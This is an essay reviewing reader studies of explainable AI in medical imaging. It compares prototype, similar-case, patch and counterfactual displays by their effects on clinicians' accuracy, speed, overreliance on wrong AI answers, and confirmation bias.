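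The average combines two groups with different results. The reported rates imply that specialists changed 12 answers, ten for the better, while residents changed four, three for the worse. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, and none of the residents did. Residents nevertheless rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did. With so few changes, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to judge a display by how useful its readers say it is.

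Retrieval can also mislead when it finds the wrong neighbours. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, and the most similar cases were labelled as having no fracture. For another patient, who had no fracture, the closest case had one. Cabitza and colleagues point out that the first mistake is more dangerous, because a missed fracture may go untreated, while further imaging would correct a false alarm.

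In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave readers explanations for and against a diagnosis. Fregosi (2025) contrasts this "judicial" design with the usual "oracular" one, in which a system gives a single recommendation meant to persuade the user. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the ten readers became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Their confidence also rose, particularly on complex cases (p = 0.034). Less experienced readers benefited less, perhaps because they had more to weigh up. Ten readers are too few to show how far the result would hold elsewhere.

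### Accuracy with highlighted patches

In the trial reported in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, first unaided, then with the AI's answer and confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes around the patches that counted most towards disease. The AI was a sparse BagNet, which builds its answer from small patches, so the boxes mark evidence it used.

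Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the network classified exactly 75% of them correctly.

| Aid | Accuracy, all images | Healthy eyes | Mild disease | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| AI answer and confidence | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| AI answer, confidence and patches | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

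Most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer. With the answer alone, the ophthalmologists were about as accurate as the network. Adding the patches raised accuracy by a further 2.8 percentage points, which was not significant.

The researchers conclude that the patches helped most with difficult decisions, because only the version with patches was significantly better than no aid for mild disease. But the direct comparison between the two kinds of AI help gives p = 0.13, so the trial does not establish that the patches added anything for mild disease, though a larger trial might. Three of the six readers co-authored the study and had earlier marked lesions on other images to evaluate the same network.

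### Similar images of skin disease

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger comparison, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. According to a summary from MIT's institute for medical engineering (IMES), *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or text from a large language model. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses.

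Similar images were not the most helpful format for either lay people or physicians. When the AI was right, the language model's text raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than similar images or the prediction alone did, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone. It raised their accuracy by 25.8%, compared with 17.7% when the text was added, though that difference was not significant.

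Pathologists have also tried image retrieval. Cabitza and colleagues describe SMILY, a tool that searches for similar tissue images, and note that research on it focused on improving the search and helping pathologists refine its results. Better matches may not change a pathologist's diagnosis, so measuring search quality cannot replace a reader study that measures diagnostic accuracy.

### Reading time

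In the ophthalmologists' trial, the patches improved speed more clearly than accuracy. Readers took 11.7 seconds per image with patches and 15.9 with only the AI's answer. The patches probably helped them find lesions faster, since lesions can be only a few pixels wide. Practice may also explain part of the difference if they did the three tasks in the order listed, although they were no faster in the second task than in the first.

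Cabitza and colleagues designed their similar-case display to make the doctor do more work, and they call it "frictional AI". The doctor has to commit to an answer and then look at three more X-rays, one of which is evidence against that answer. The researchers hope the extra effort will keep doctors from relying too heavily on software and losing their skills. A hospital that wants faster screening could therefore reject a display that a hospital wanting more careful reading accepts.

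### Noticing when the AI is wrong

A display can raise average accuracy and still make a wrong answer harder to reject. To detect this, researchers have to include cases where the AI is wrong and report the results for those cases separately. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested safety in this or a similar way. Two of the six had positive results, both from Cabitza's group. That group's similar-case study gave the doctors no AI answer, so it could not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

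The most direct test of prototypes is *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024). Six radiologists judged the malignancy of 36 lung nodules on CT images with help from Proto-Caps, a model that predicts malignancy, scores attributes such as roundness, and shows a training nodule as the prototype for each attribute. They saw only the malignancy prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the other 12. The AI was wrong about half of each set.

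The radiologists did best with prototypes when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse with prototypes than without them, while the scores alone made little difference. They also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when the explanations were more detailed.

The study is small. For each display, six radiologists judged six wrong predictions, giving 36 decisions, and a harder set of nodules could explain part of the drop. The radiologists also saw only a single slice, although they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan, which may have made them more willing to accept advice. On the other hand, Proto-Caps has a reported accuracy of 93%, so a radiologist using it in a hospital would meet errors far less often than in the study and might be less alert to them.

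In the ophthalmologists' trial, by contrast, neither the network's answer nor the patches significantly changed readers' accuracy when the network was wrong. There were only 90 such decisions with each kind of aid, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In these cases, readers were also faster with patches than with the answer alone, which could mean that they spotted the mistake sooner or that they accepted it sooner.

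Doctors may find it easier to check a box drawn around a suspected lesion than a prototype match. An ophthalmologist can see whether a box on a retinal image contains a lesion. A prototype of a round nodule can match a new nodule well even when the malignancy prediction is wrong, so checking the match doesn't expose the error. No trial has tested this difference by comparing the two displays on the same images.

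In the skin trial, wrong AI answers lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1% when the language model explained it, the largest drop of any display. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians were more likely than lay people to catch the AI's errors.

Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong AI suggestions.

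### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A prototype display can encourage this bias because the doctor sees a label and then a picture the software chose for resembling the patient's image. Baniecki and Biecek raised the same concern about their bird and car prototypes.

*HIVE* (2022) tested four kinds of explanation, including ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants also judged the similarity of image patches differently from the prototype networks. Because the participants were not doctors and the photographs were not medical, the later study of six radiologists is more relevant evidence, despite its small size.

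Similar cases appear to be persuasive on their own. In *Cases Are King*, a general user study, how closely an earlier case resembled the new one affected how convincing people found the system's decision and how much they trusted it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that people's average rate of agreement with the AI was 0.76 when it showed examples and 0.63 when it listed how much each feature contributed. More agreement improves diagnosis when the AI is right but worsens it when the AI is wrong.

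The timing of the AI's suggestion also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues report that participants in both groups of the skin trial did worse on the AI's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first is easy to build into a hospital system, though it takes time. Showing the closest case from the opposite class is also easy if the archive holds verified cases of both classes. Both steps give the doctor something to compare with the AI's label, though neither makes the explanation more faithful.

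### Displays in clinical use

Similar-case search has reached hospitals and clinics. Examples include the Siemens Healthineers system for lung CT, the tool for eye tumours, and DermEngine, a commercial dermatology platform that finds visually similar images taken with a skin scope. These tools find similar cases but do not explain a classifier's answer.

Ud Din and colleagues found four studies of explanations in real or near-real clinical settings, none of which used prototypes, similar cases or counterfactuals. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients, and their diagnoses did not change. In another, at three centres, doctors graded narrowing of the neck arteries significantly better with AI and heatmaps. Prototype displays could likewise help doctors or make no difference in clinical practice.

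None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better, and none followed doctors over time. It is therefore unknown whether doctors learn when to distrust a display, stop looking at it, or come to depend on it.

### Developers, doctors and trainees

The same explanation can work well for one user and badly for another. A developer auditing a model wants to know what drives its answers across thousands of images. A doctor with one patient has to decide whether to act on the label, perhaps in a few seconds. A trainee wants to get better at doing the task without the software. The table compares what each method can offer these users.

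| Explanation | Developer auditing a model | Doctor reading one case | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch prototypes | A list of learned patterns to search for shortcuts | A place to look, which may not be what produced the label | Typical findings to compare, if someone has checked them |
| Nearest examples | Mislabelled or unbalanced training data | Past cases to compare with the patient | Practice in comparing whole cases |
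| Perturbation | A test of whether the score depends on a region | A map of where the evidence lies, but not of what it is | The same map, with less experience to interpret it |
| Counterfactual images | Features that change the answer, including ones spread over the image | What the classifier would need to see to change its answer | A clear but possibly exaggerated picture of a sign |

The case for counterfactuals is strongest for developers, who can look at many images, run follow-up tests and ask experts what changed. An audit like DeGrave and colleagues' takes far more time than a doctor could spend on a single patient. Prototypes are useful to developers when there are few enough to inspect, as in Nauta and colleagues' skin network. In their work on synthetic nodules, Gallée and colleagues suggest also showing the prototypes furthest from a new image, which could reveal what would lead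 the network to another diagnosis.

Past cases with confirmed diagnoses can help a doctor even without the classifier, because the doctor can compare them directly with the patient. The two clinicians who helped design the study of spinal fractures said that doctors are used to learning from comparable cases in textbooks, articles and conference talks. A prototype patch without a confirmed diagnosis or a clinical name is much less useful.

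The reader studies do not show that trainees gain the most from examples. None of the orthopaedic residents improved, and less experienced readers gained less than experienced ones from explanations for and against a diagnosis. The radiologists in the nodule study said that attribute scores and prototypes reminded them of the criteria for malignancy. Researchers would have to test trainees later without the aid to find out whether such reminders teach them anything.

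### Why a benefit to readers is no proof of faithfulness

A display can improve a person's answers without reflecting how the classifier reached its label. Suppose a classifier had learned to rely on the camera's colour balance, and a hospital added boxes from a separate program that finds haemorrhages. Doctors would probably find haemorrhages faster, and their accuracy might rise, but they would learn nothing from the boxes about why the classifier gave its label. In the spinal fracture study, the similar cases could have helped the specialists even though there was no classifier.

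*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues for accepting unfaithful explanations when they work. It points out that people rely on human experts' explanations, which often do not match how the experts reached their conclusions. It also cites a study in which radiologists working with AI found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's answer alone. This is a good argument for using a display that a trial has shown to help, but it does not justify trusting the display in a new hospital, where the classifier may rely on something else and the doctors would have no warning.

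Faithful explanations can also fail to help doctors. The sparse BagNet uses the patches it displays to calculate its prediction, but showing them did not make doctors significantly more accurate than showing the prediction alone. Faithfully showing a shortcut might even make doctors less likely to agree with the AI on images where the shortcut happened to give the right label.

Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group of doctors the real explanations and another group equally plausible ones from a different classifier with the same labels. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from seeing relevant images or image regions. If only the first group learned to catch the classifier's mistakes, that would be evidence that the real explanations carried information about the classifier.
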